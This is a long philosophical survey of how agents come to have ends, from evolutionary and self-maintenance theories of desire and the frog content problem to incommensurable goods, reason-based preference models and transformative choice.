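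### What selection favours and what an animal wants

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Selection favoured this behaviour because it leaves the cuckoo with no competition for food, but as Dennett remarks, the chick has no inkling of that. It may want the eggs gone, or only want relief from the feeling of something against its back.

The British philosopher David Papineau tied wants to functions more closely. On his theory, a desire is satisfied by the effect that selection favoured it for producing. This works well for hunger, which selection favoured for getting animals fed, but badly for sexual desire. If selection favoured sexual desire because it led to babies, a couple who successfully used contraception would frustrate their own desire. New desires are also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to dance round a magnolia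 tree wearing carrots for horns, which has presumably never helped anyone to have descendants. Papineau could say that people build new desires out of older concepts, but he would then have to explain why they don't build all their desires this way.

Paul Pietroski (1992) invented a case in which what an animal wants is entirely different from the biological function of its desire. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill represents a place with fewer snorf, even if that kimu has never seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one. Yet Pietroski points out that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd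 of snorf.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's description on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. It is a better reason, but that doesn't make it the kimu's reason. People, for example, get up at five just to watch a sunrise. The flag seems to settle what the kimu are after, because it shows what they do when redness and safety no longer go together. Their history can't show this, because the two had always gone together.

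Petersen takes a similar view of people. He thinks that nature designed them, imperfectly, to reproduce, and did so by making eating, sex and looking after children rewarding. He thinks these rewards point at least as well towards happiness or satisfaction with life as towards reproduction, so it doesn't follow that reproduction is people's final goal.

### Keith Stanovich: whose goals?

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines for their genes. Dennett turned this into a story about someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry her and keep her safe. She can't foresee four centuries of dangers, so she has to let the robot make its own plans, and it may eventually take up projects that do nothing for her. Human beings are in the robot's position, except that nobody planned them and genes don't want anything, since a gene's "interests"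 are only whatever gets it copied.

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich used this picture to distinguish goals that serve a person's genes from goals that serve the person. Most goals, such as not falling off a cliff, serve both. But a taste for fat and sugar that helped people through lean winters can give a man a heart attack at sixty, long after he has had his children. Stanovich thought that the older, automatic parts of the mind are more likely to push people toward what once served their genes, and that slow, deliberate thinking is better at serving their long-term goals. He thought people should put their own interests first when these conflict with those of their genes.

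Stanovich didn't think deliberate goals were safe either. People pick up many of them from the culture around them, and an idea, like a chain letter, can spread because it is good at spreading, without benefiting the people who hold it. So he wanted people to examine their acquired goals as well, and he used Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires to explain how.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't divide a woman's desires into her own and her genes'. Her craving for a doughnut is hers too. Her love for her children helps spread her genes as much as anything she does, and she would be right to reject advice to rebel against it. She has a reason to resist the doughnut because she also wants to be alive at eighty. The fact that selection favoured a desire therefore gives her no reason to either satisfy or resist it. She has to decide by considering the other things she cares about,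 which selection also helped shape.

### Sharon Street: reflection with evolved materials

The American philosopher Sharon Street thought that this had large consequences. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argued against realists, who think that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone's attitudes happen to be. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection strongly influenced people's most basic evaluations, such as that their children's survival matters and that they should return favours. Those who felt otherwise tended to leave fewer descendants.
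2. When people reflect on an evaluation, they test it against other evaluations, because they have nothing else to test it with. So even careful reflection starts from evolved materials.
3. If selection's influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, people could have arrived near the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
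4. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt strongly that they should feed their children did feed them, and the children lived, whether or not the feeling was true.
5. So it is more plausible that what is worth pursuing depends on what people value.

Street borrows an example from Darwin, who suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

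William FitzPatrick and others reply that the origin of an ability doesn't limit what people can do with it. Selection presumably gave people some ability to count because it helped them keep track of food or enemies. They later proved theorems about prime numbers, which had never helped anyone survive. Similarly, people who began by caring about their own families have come to think that the suffering of strangers and animals matters, and sometimes act on that belief to their families' disadvantage. Perhaps they formed that belief by recognizing that suffering is bad whoever feels it.

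The reply shows that evolved starting points don't fix where reflection ends, but it does less to support realism. Mathematicians from very different backgrounds agree about which proofs work, which is some evidence that they have discovered facts. People who reflect carefully about how to live agree much less. Street can also say that people came to care about strangers by extending a concern that selection favoured, and that reasoners with the instincts of bees might have extended a different one.

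Both sides can accept that people can change their ends a great deal. Street's argument is about where evaluations come from and what could make them true. Like Williams, she thinks a person can question any of their evaluations but can't set them all aside at once.

### Interests that come from staying alive

Evolutionary accounts make an animal's purposes depend on its ancestors. This leads to a strange result in a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987, in which particles in a swamp come together by coincidence to form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory his heart has no function and he has no desires, even if he walks straight to a tap and drinks. Her defenders answer that he could lack these things despite appearances, just as a liquid could look and taste exactly like water but have a different chemistry. This answer is easier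 to accept about the function of his heart than about his thirst.

Other philosophers look for an organism's interests in what keeps it alive now. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009 that a part of an organism has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn produces and maintains that part. The heart keeps the body alive, and the body builds and repairs the heart. They also require the organisation to have different parts that contribute in different ways. This excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself alight by melting wax and drawing in air but has no such parts. The man on the electric pole also tests this account, because his grip and the current keep each other going, but the current only clenches his hand and does not produce or repair it.

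In the same year Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used self-maintenance to define an agent. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be a source of activity rather than just being pushed about, and regulate its dealings with its surroundings by a norm that comes from what it needs to continue existing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three requirements. It can do well or badly because it will break down without sugar.

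On this view, Swampman has interests as soon as he appears, because he will die without water. The view also fits the sailor with scurvy, who needed vitamin C without wanting it. But needing something doesn't make it a goal, and animals and people do many things that have little to do with staying alive.

Most Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. An older, Aristotelian approach can explain this, because it takes an animal's ends from the whole life cycle of its kind, which includes reproducing as well as staying alive. McAdam's *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (2007) uses this approach to explain when a movement is an animal's own. He argues that an animal moves itself when its desires move it, because the role of desire is to track the animal's good. Similarly, a football team scores when one player throws the ball and another runs with it, because those are their roles in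 the team. Mossio and his colleagues later dealt with reproduction by arguing that a self-maintaining organisation can extend over several generations. This explains why the salmon's eggs have a function, but it also means that what the salmon maintains is no longer herself. Her interests and those of her descendants can therefore diverge again, much as Stanovich said a person's interests and her genes' can.

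### Habits that keep themselves going

Humans go further than salmon when they climb Everest, starve themselves for a cause or give up sleep to finish a novel. Di Paolo and Barandiaran explain this by arguing that a habit can maintain itself somewhat as an organism does. For example, a woman who plays the fiddle every evening keeps her fingers supple and her ear sharp. Friends come round on Thursdays expecting a tune, and she feels restless if she misses two evenings. Each time she plays, she strengthens the conditions that lead her to play again, and they would fade if she stopped for a year. The habit can persist even if it does nothing for her health.

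In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model of self-sustaining habits. A simple simulated agent became more likely to repeat whatever it had recently done in a given situation, and its unused tendencies decayed. Some patterns of movement lasted because performing them kept them strong. The model shows that habits could sustain themselves without serving any need, but nobody would say the simulated agent cared about its movements.

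Allport had made a similar point about the banker who still longs for the sea. The newer account adds an explanation of how the motive survives after its original cause has gone. But smoking and nail-biting sustain themselves at least as well as fiddling does. If a self-sustaining habit were enough to create an interest, the smoker's interest in cigarettes would be as genuine as the fiddler's in music.

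Di Paolo and Barandiaran can reply that habits form a network, and that a person's interests depend on the whole network. If the smoker also sings and plays football, cigarettes disrupt more of her life than they support. This is plausible for her, but a heroin user's friendships, daily routine and income may all depend on the drug, so that her habits support one another very well. Good fit can't show that someone is living as she would want to, just as it couldn't for Helen, whose ends might fit together because she had talked herself into them.

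Some ends don't depend on repetition. A man who has never missed a meal may go on hunger strike once, and a woman may leave her house to a lifeboat charity and never think about lifeboats again. Older habits, such as standing by one's friends or keeping one's word, may explain these decisions. But if any lasting concern counts as a habit, the account explains little about what the concern is for. The woman could have signed the same will because she cared about sailors or because she cared about her late husband's good opinion.

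### What the frog was after

The same difficulty arises for the frog that snaps at a small metal ball. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and in a pond many of those are flies. Jerry Fodor (1990) argued that we can't determine from natural selection whether the frog is after flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

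The usual answer is that selection favours a trait because of what the trait causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also go together, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got fed by catching small dark moving things, and both the catching and the feeding helped keep them alive.

Millikan argues that the signal from the frog's eye means that food is there. She asks what had to be true for snapping to help the frog's ancestors. Snapping fed them only when something nutritious was in front of them, so a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same method to a monkey's alarm call, whose meaning depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave, not on the monkey that gives it. Critics object that the method makes the meaning too specific. Snapping helped a frog only if the fly carried no disease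 and no crow was nearby, but it is hard to believe that the signal means that there are no crows. Millikan can exclude things that never vary, such as gravity, but it is less clear how she can exclude crows, which come and go.

Karen Neander argues that a frog's eye represents its target as something small, dark and moving. Selection can favour an eye only for responding to things it does respond to, and a frog's eye has never responded to nourishment. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly. A frog can still make mistakes. If a certain part of its brain is damaged, it will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own legs, which are neither small nor fly-like.

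Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets normally lead them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets are there to indicate low oxygen, but not if they are there to indicate magnetic north, and Dretske could find nothing to decide between the two. In 1986 he suggested that an animal's inner states have definite content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A dog that knows its owner by sight, and then learns the sound of her car, is plausibly keeping track of her and not of any one sign. By that standard, a frog with a single inborn way of detecting prey isn't definitely after flies. Dretske later stopped treating learning as a condition for having content at all, partly, it seems, because that would mean inborn perception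 has no content.

Dennett denies that there is any further fact to find. He describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and is shipped to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal. The unchanged machine accepts those too. Whether it now detects quarter-balboas correctly or mistakes them for quarters depends on what its owners chose it for. Dennett thinks that natural selection plays the owners' part for frogs and people, and that when two accounts of what selection favoured fit equally well, neither is the true one.

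Neander and Millikan may be less opposed than they seem, because Neander is describing what the frog sees and Millikan what its snapping is for. Similarly, a man picking blackberries looks for dark ones because he wants ripe ones. But he would stop if he found that someone had dyed the berries, whereas a frog that has swallowed one pellet snaps at the next. Pietroski's red flag test, applied to the frog, suggests that it is after small dark moving things, although its evolutionary history suggests that it is after food. If both kinds of evidence are relevant and they conflict, Dennett's answer seems right for the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that none of the many earlier proposals is convincing, then proposes its own solution.

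Some animals' goals are less uncertain than others'. Petersen imagines giving the frog more senses and a memory. If it also had to sense warmth before it snapped, it could no longer be after just anything small, dark and moving. If it left the pond when pellets began to outnumber flies, we would have good reason to say that it was looking for flies. Real toads have some of this ability, since a toad that has tried to eat a bumblebee will usually refuse the next one.

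People are much further along the same scale, but Dennett thinks some indeterminacy remains for them too. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another explosive gas, and they call it glug. Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are mistaken. If one of them wants a jar of glug, there may be no fact about whether a jar of acetylene would give him what he wants. Once somebody explains the difference, he can decide for himself whether acetylene will do, which would be a case of specification.

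Many philosophers reject this, because people seem to know directly what they mean and what they want. A woman waiting outside an operating theatre knows that she wants her son to live. Dennett can accept this, because his examples all involve two things that the agent has never encountered separately, whereas the woman can easily tell her son's living from his dying. His argument gives more reason to expect people's ends to be vague in borderline cases than to doubt that people have ends at all.

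### Two agents who act alike

A more general argument that behaviour can't reveal goals doesn't depend on things that happen to go together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows an agent's policy, which is everything she would do in every situation. They represent what the agent wants by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns these wants into actions, and it includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy is then *p*(*R*), and the observer has to work backwards from it to *p* and *R*.

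Suppose that Ana buys a drink from a kiosk every morning and always chooses tea over coffee. At least four descriptions fit:

- She prefers tea and is good at getting what she prefers.
- She prefers coffee and reliably does the worst she can by her own preferences.
- She has no preferences, and a fixed routine makes her order tea.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and succeeds every time.

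The perverse description can be made to fit any policy. Every planner *p* has a contrary planner −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If the contrary planner is given the opposite reward function, the two minus signs cancel, and (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). In Ana's case, *R* gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and a competent planner picks the higher score. The opposite function gives tea −1 and coffee 0, and the contrary planner picks the lower score. Both choose tea. Watching Ana at other kiosks or in other countries wouldn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because both fit everything she does.

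Any reward function fits any policy, since some planner will always turn one into the other. Most of these planners are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual way scientists rule out absurd ones, doesn't help enough. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the sensible description of Ana into the perverse one takes only a short instruction to reverse two signs. The descriptions on which she has no preferences, or wants only to do what she does, are among the simplest that fit.

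They also argue, but don't prove, that the description people would accept is more complicated than these. It would have to specify how far each of Ana's choices departs from what she really wants, for instance how much an irrelevant number she has just seen affects what she will pay for chocolate. People from different cultures disagree about this, and the same person can change her mind about whether a choice was rational. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the description people would accept is very short.

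Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that working out what a person wants requires assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree. If a friend drops his keys down a drain and swears, people assume he didn't want to lose them.

The swearing doesn't refute the perverse description, because speech is also behaviour. If Ana says she loves tea, a contrary planner could have produced those words too. Evolution doesn't refute it either. Selection depends on what animals do, so it would favour an animal that sought death and always failed exactly as much as one that sought life and succeeded. Millikan's theory excludes the perverse animal by treating its goals as the effects that explain why its behaviour spread. The rule is reasonable, but it is itself a normative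 assumption. It also risks giving people the wrong goals, since Armstrong and Mindermann think human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

This shows that Ana's behaviour, even all of it, doesn't settle by itself what she wants. There could still be a fact about what she wants. If she enjoys tea and finds coffee disgusting, the perverse description is false even though it predicts everything she does. Dennett would answer that enjoyment is partly a matter of what she goes back to and what she avoids. The dispute is then about whether feelings are anything more than such patterns, and neither the frog case nor the mathematics settles that.

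### Fixed or open, determinate or indeterminate

The table below sorts ends by revisability and determinacy. "Fixed" means that the agent can't drop or revise the end by reflecting on it, wherever it came from. Love fixes the mother's end in the way Frankfurt described. Happiness would go in the same cell as the frog's end if Kant was right that everyone necessarily wants it and nobody can say definitely what it is. Helen's end was in the bottom right cell when she began to plan, and moved towards the bottom left as she worked out what a good retirement would include.

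| | Determinate | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | A mother wants her son to survive an operation and could not stop wanting it. | A frog snaps at a passing speck, and nothing settles whether it is after food or anything small, dark and moving. |
| **Open** | A runner aims to finish a marathon in under four hours, and may decide next week not to enter. | Helen wants a good retirement but hasn't yet settled what would count as one. |

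## 1980 to 2026: choosing and combining goods that reason does not rank

Helen struggled because her end was vague, but a person can know exactly what two lives would contain and still find that neither seems better. Since 1980, several philosophers have argued that reason leaves some choices between goods unsettled, even for people who are well informed and reason well, and that people settle them by choosing.

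### Why a small improvement does not settle the choice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example in 1986. Suppose that Nadia could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither seems better to her, so perhaps they are equally good. But if two things are exactly equal, a slight improvement to either should make it the better one. When two shops sell the same kettle at the same price, a pound off at one of them settles where to buy it. If the law firm adds £500 to Nadia's salary, though, she still doesn't find that law is the better career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this small-improvement argument. In Nadia's case it runs:

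1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with the extra £500 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is not better than the musical one.
4. So the original two careers were not equally good either.

Here, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of Raz's argument in 1958. It was about preferences, and Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa, who had faced his choice between Harvard and Columbia the year before.

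The invented scores for that choice show how a small improvement can leave it unsettled. Harvard won by 6 points when culture had a weight of 2, and lost by 8 when it had a weight of 4. Suppose that both weightings are reasonable and neither is favoured. An extra point for comfort, which had a weight of 3 each time, would add 3 to Harvard's total. Harvard would then win by 9 or lose by 5, so the choice would still be open. A large improvement could settle it. If instead enough of the Raiffas' friends moved to Harvard to raise its culture score from 4 to 7, Harvard would win under both weightings, by 12 points or by 4.

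Some philosophers think Nadia doesn't know enough. If one career would be slightly better for her, premise 1 is false even though she can't tell. This is hard to rule out, but it becomes less plausible as she learns more. She might spend a year in each career and still be no nearer an answer.

John Broome and others think that such cases involve vagueness. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, in which it is neither true nor false that law is better than music. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from a complete failure of comparison.

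The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the options do compare, but in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step up the series couldn't make him incomparable with the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The weakness of this argument is that it resembles the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, even though removing enough of them does.

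If Nadia is only ignorant, there is an answer and she should keep looking for it. On the other views, she may have nothing left to discover.

### Finnis: seven goods and no ranking

The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis explained choices like Nadia's by the variety of human goods. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he lists seven: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (ordering one's life and actions intelligently) and religion, which he defines broadly enough to include an atheist's interest in whether the universe has a source. He calls them basic because no further good explains why they are worth having, and none is merely a means to another or a form of it. People don't choose what counts as a basic good, and Finnis doesn't infer the list from facts about human nature. He thinks anyone with enough experience can see, for example,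 that it is better to be well informed than muddled.

He defends the value of knowledge by arguing that the sceptic's own assertion counts against scepticism. Someone who seriously argues that knowledge isn't worth having presumably thinks that this is itself worth knowing. The reply is awkward for a sceptic who cares about truth, but it proves little. The sceptic may only want to end the conversation, and even a sincere sceptic need value only this one truth.

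Finnis holds that each basic good can seem the most important when a person concentrates on it. Knowledge can seem so to a scholar absorbed in her work, and life to a drowning man. He concludes that the goods have no objective order of importance. But nobody has time to pursue them all equally, so each person has to give priority to some. A scholar may spend most of her life on research and see little of her friends, though she would be wrong to think friendship has no value in itself. Finnis thinks she should consider her abilities, circumstances and tastes, and commit herself to a coherent plan of life. Even then, several plans may remain reasonable, and only her choice settles which one she follows. Aquinas had similarly said that a person can want or pass over any partial good.

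Critics object that some rankings are obvious. Suppose a man goes on playing chess while a child drowns in the pond beside him. Finnis can say that the man treats the child unfairly, since he would want someone to interrupt a game to save him. This explains why the man acts wrongly, and it doesn't require ranking life above play. But the answer doesn't help if the man plays on while his own house burns down with him inside, because he wrongs nobody else. Finnis could say that a dead man can't play chess, so the player is damaging both goods. But the man would be just as foolish if he never wanted to play another game after this one.

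Finnis also argues that it is always wrong to choose directly against a basic good, partly because no calculation could show that the benefits outweigh the damage. Incommensurability can't support this conclusion by itself, because it also means that no calculation could show that the damage outweighs the benefits.

People can combine Finnis's seven goods into very different lives, but he doesn't think they can add an eighth. He says other worthwhile aims are ways of pursuing one or more of the seven. Gardening, for instance, might combine play with aesthetic experience. His list is hard to refute because, like McDougall's list of instincts, it is broad enough to fit almost anything people do.

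### Raz: what reasons leave to the will

Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, contrasts two conceptions of acting for reasons. On the rationalist conception, a person typically does what she thinks her strongest reasons support. On the classical conception, which Raz prefers, her reasons typically make several options eligible, meaning it would be reasonable to choose any of them, and her will selects one. Reasons do sometimes require one option, as when a car is coming towards Nadia and she has to step out of the way. When she chooses a career, her reasons may rule out surgery, because she faints at the sight of blood, but leave both law and music eligible.

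Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work, describes someone who gets a small pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. The reasons for each are clear, but they are so different that she may be unable to rank them. The reviewer points out that she could rationally choose charity in one situation and the cleaner in another that was the same in every relevant respect.

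According to *beyond rationalism how reasons explain action*, Raz accepts that an agent's view of her reasons usually isn't enough to explain her choice. Nadia's love of Mozart explains why she would become a musician, but not why she turned down law, which she also had good reason to choose. Scotus faced the same difficulty in explaining Anna's choice between her friend and the sailing trip. Raz can say that a complete explanation may include causes that are not reasons. If Nadia had just heard a good concert when she decided, the concert could help explain her choice without making music a better career for her.

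The economist Amartya Sen proposed that justifying a choice requires only that no alternative is better. By that standard, Nadia can justify choosing either career. She could justify neither if her choice had to be at least as good as every alternative. Sen's requirement seems more reasonable, since refusing both careers would leave her worse off.

It has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose Nadia becomes a clarinettist, and later has the chance of a legal job slightly worse than the one she turned down. Neither that job nor her present one is better, so she may switch. Then she may switch again, to an orchestra slightly worse than her first. Finally, she pays a fee to get back her place in the first orchestra, which is better than her current one. She could justify each step, but she ends up where she started, with less money.

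The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two sensible replies. The first is that a career is worthwhile only if a person stays with it, so someone who keeps switching gets the benefits of neither. The second, from Broome, is that when Nadia chooses law over music, she also decides to choose law over any worse career in music. She may change her mind later if she disowns that decision. Her past choice therefore matters to what she does next, but it is not obvious why it should if she could just as reasonably have chosen music.

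### Chang: making a reason by committing oneself

Chang answers that choosing can change what a person has reason to do. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines that you are dating Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan. Emptying it seems to be the nurses' job if you have no commitment to him, but once you have committed yourself to him, you may see the full bedpan as a reason to empty it yourself.

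Chang argues that no belief, desire or intention explains this change. Merely intending to give Harry a kidney can't create a reason to give him one. An unhappy wife may despise her husband, have no wish to help him, and still be committed to him. Chang thinks a commitment is an act of will by which you make someone's interests reasons for you. She compares it to giving a word a meaning. If a philosophy teacher decides that "glig" will mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", that is what it means when she uses it. Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't require anyone else to know about it.

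Chang calls reasons of this kind voluntarist. She calls other reasons, such as the reason not to cause needless suffering, given, because they don't depend on anyone's will. In her view, people can create voluntarist reasons only when their given reasons "run out", that is, when those reasons favour neither option and the options aren't equal, or when they favour one option but by no definite amount. Voluntarist reasons also can't reverse what the given reasons have already settled.

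So if Nadia commits herself to music, she may have most reason to be a musician, although she didn't before. When the law firm calls again, she no longer faces her original choice, which is how Chang would keep her from cycling between the options. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang 2009) uses the same idea to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street while others have most reason to teach or go scuba diving.

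Other changes can explain much of this. Once Nadia has chosen music, she may buy an expensive clarinet, and a teacher may turn away another pupil for her. Chang accepts that these effects produce further given reasons, so testing her view requires a case without them. Suppose Nadia commits herself to music at midnight, tells nobody, and gets a call from the law firm at eight in the morning. Chang's view implies that she already has a new reason to refuse. A critic could say that accepting would be fickle, which is different from ignoring a reason. It is hard to find anything in the example that favours Chang's view over the critic's.

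G. A. Cohen raised a more serious worry about attempts to base all reasons on the will. If willing were enough to create reasons, a Mafioso could give himself decisive reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. Chang replies that the Mafioso has most given reason not to shoot and that no commitment can change this, so it does not follow that he ought to shoot. She allows that his commitment may give him more reason to shoot than he had before, though many people will think it gives him none. Her given reasons also protect her view from Taylor's objection to radical choice in Sartre, since on her account the student's mother and country have claims on him before he decides.

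The reply does less to answer the worry about whim when the given reasons have run out. Chang says that a person can have a good reason to commit herself instead of tossing a coin, such as the value of taking charge of her own life. But she thinks it makes no sense to ask what reason someone has to will one thing rather than another, just as it makes no sense to ask why "glig" should have one meaning rather than another. Nadia can also withdraw her commitment by an act of will. Chang points out that this may have bad consequences, because other people may have come to rely on the commitment, but at eight in the morning nobody has. So Nadia's reason to refuse lasts only as long as she keeps willing it, and it can't do much to keep her steady if she wavers.

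In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that no appeal to social practices, principles, interests or values adequately explains the power to create reasons. She concludes that we need another kind of explanation, though a sceptic may find it easier to conclude that people don't have this power.

### Dietrich and List: a fixed weighing and changing motives

Chang thinks that people add to their reasons. Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a formal model in which preferences change because different reasons become active. In standard models of rational choice, new information can change only a person's preferences about uncertain prospects, not her basic preferences. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) derives those basic preferences from properties of the options.

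At any time, some properties motivate the agent and others don't. Let *M* be the set of properties that motivate her now. The agent also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks bundles of properties and stays the same whatever *M* contains. If *x* ≿ *y* means that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, then in state *M*:

*x* ≿ *y* if and only if {*P* in *M* : *x* has *P*} ≥ {*P* in *M* : *y* has *P*}

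To compare two options, she considers only the motivating properties of each and sees which bundle ranks higher. In Dietrich and List's example, the options are cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither, and she ranks health above sweetness. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If she stops thinking about health, she prefers the sweet one.

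The same thing can happen with Raiffa's job offers. Suppose Harvard is better for research and comfort, while his friends are at Columbia. Under his fixed weighing, research and comfort together outweigh friends, but friends outweigh either one alone.

| What motivates him | Harvard's bundle | Columbia's bundle | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, comfort and friends | Research and comfort | Friends | Harvard |
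| Research and friends | Research | Friends | Columbia |
| Comfort and friends | Comfort | Friends | Columbia |
| Research and comfort | Research and comfort | Nothing | Harvard |
| None of them | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

The same thing happens with the original scores if research, comfort and culture have weights of 4, 4 and 2. Harvard wins by 68 to 62, but if comfort is left out, Columbia wins by 38 to 36. Raiffa's preference could change just because he stopped thinking about his salary, without his learning anything new or changing how much he values anything.

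Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can represent an agent's preferences in every motivational state exactly when two assumptions hold. The first is that she is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. The second is that her preference between two options stays the same when a property that neither option has starts to motivate her. The proof requires that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the motivating properties they share.

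Ignoring comfort differs from giving it a weight of zero, because the model also predicts that when comfort matters to Raiffa again, it will matter as much as it did before. Testing this requires an independent way to tell what is motivating him. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the model needs extra assumptions about motivation, and they show that even simple ones have consequences. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate someone at once, she can sort her options into at most eight levels of preference, since three properties form only eight bundles.

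In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property count. Suppose you choose coffee over tea because of the taste, and the coffee is in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour counts would predict the same choice. If we say that a property counts when it is one of your reasons, we can't then use the model to explain what a reason is. Schwarz adds that the model leaves out reasons such as the rain outside, which is a good reason to carry an umbrella but not something you want for its own sake.

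*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) leaves open what the weighing relation is. The relation may record judgements about which bundles are better, or only dispositions to prefer them. Either way, the model doesn't explain where the weighing came from. It does allow people some control over their preferences, since they can influence what they will notice. A man struggling with alcohol may stay out of a bar because he knows how the wine will look to him once he is inside. But he manages his motives by relying on a weighing that the model takes as given.

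The weighing relation can also have gaps. If Raiffa's relation didn't rank research and comfort against friends, he would have no preference when all three motivated him. Raz would leave the choice to Raiffa's will. In Chang's view, Raiffa could fill the gap by committing himself to one option.

### Paul: choosing what one cannot yet imagine

All these choices involve goods that the person understands at least roughly. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul considered experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. She argues that:

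1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a woman has to compare how much she would value life with a child and life without one.
2. How much she would value life with a child depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. So she can't make the comparison.

Elizabeth Barnes replied that a woman may reasonably decide against children because of what she cares about now, whatever motherhood would feel like. Others, including Elizabeth Harman, argued that a woman deciding whether to have children can learn a good deal from parents. People choose medical treatments on other people's evidence, usually without needing to know exactly how recovery will feel.

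Paul thinks that a woman who let such evidence settle the matter would lose touch with her own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of her life. She and the sociologist Kieran Healy also pointed out that motherhood may change the preferences by which a woman judges her life. If most mothers say they are glad, that could mean that motherhood suits what they wanted beforehand, or that becoming mothers led them to want what they have. This seems the better of the two points. The evidence still has some use, but it leaves open whether a woman's preferences before or after motherhood should count.

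Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose a woman now values life with a child at 4 and life without one at 7. She would come to value life with a child at 9 if she had one, and would still value life without one at 7 if she didn't. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a share *w* of the weight, life with a child scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*, and life without one scores 7. She should therefore have the child if *w* is less than 0.4. The calculation makes the problem clearer, but she still has to decide what *w* should be.

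Paul suggests choosing instead by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. Discovery alone doesn't justify a choice, because losing a leg would also be a discovery. A curious person also already values discovery, so on Paul's proposal the woman starts from an existing good, although she may end up with ends she could not have foreseen. Chang replied in 2015 that some choices transform people in another way, because committing to a life is itself a change. In 2023 Farbod Akhlaghi drew on Paul's work to argue that people have a right to find out for themselves who they will become, so a friend may do wrong by trying to talk someone out of having a child or changing career.

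### Callard: working towards a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard objected that people seldom acquire important values through a single decision, and usually work towards them for years. In her example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. For now the music puts her to sleep, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of a symphony.

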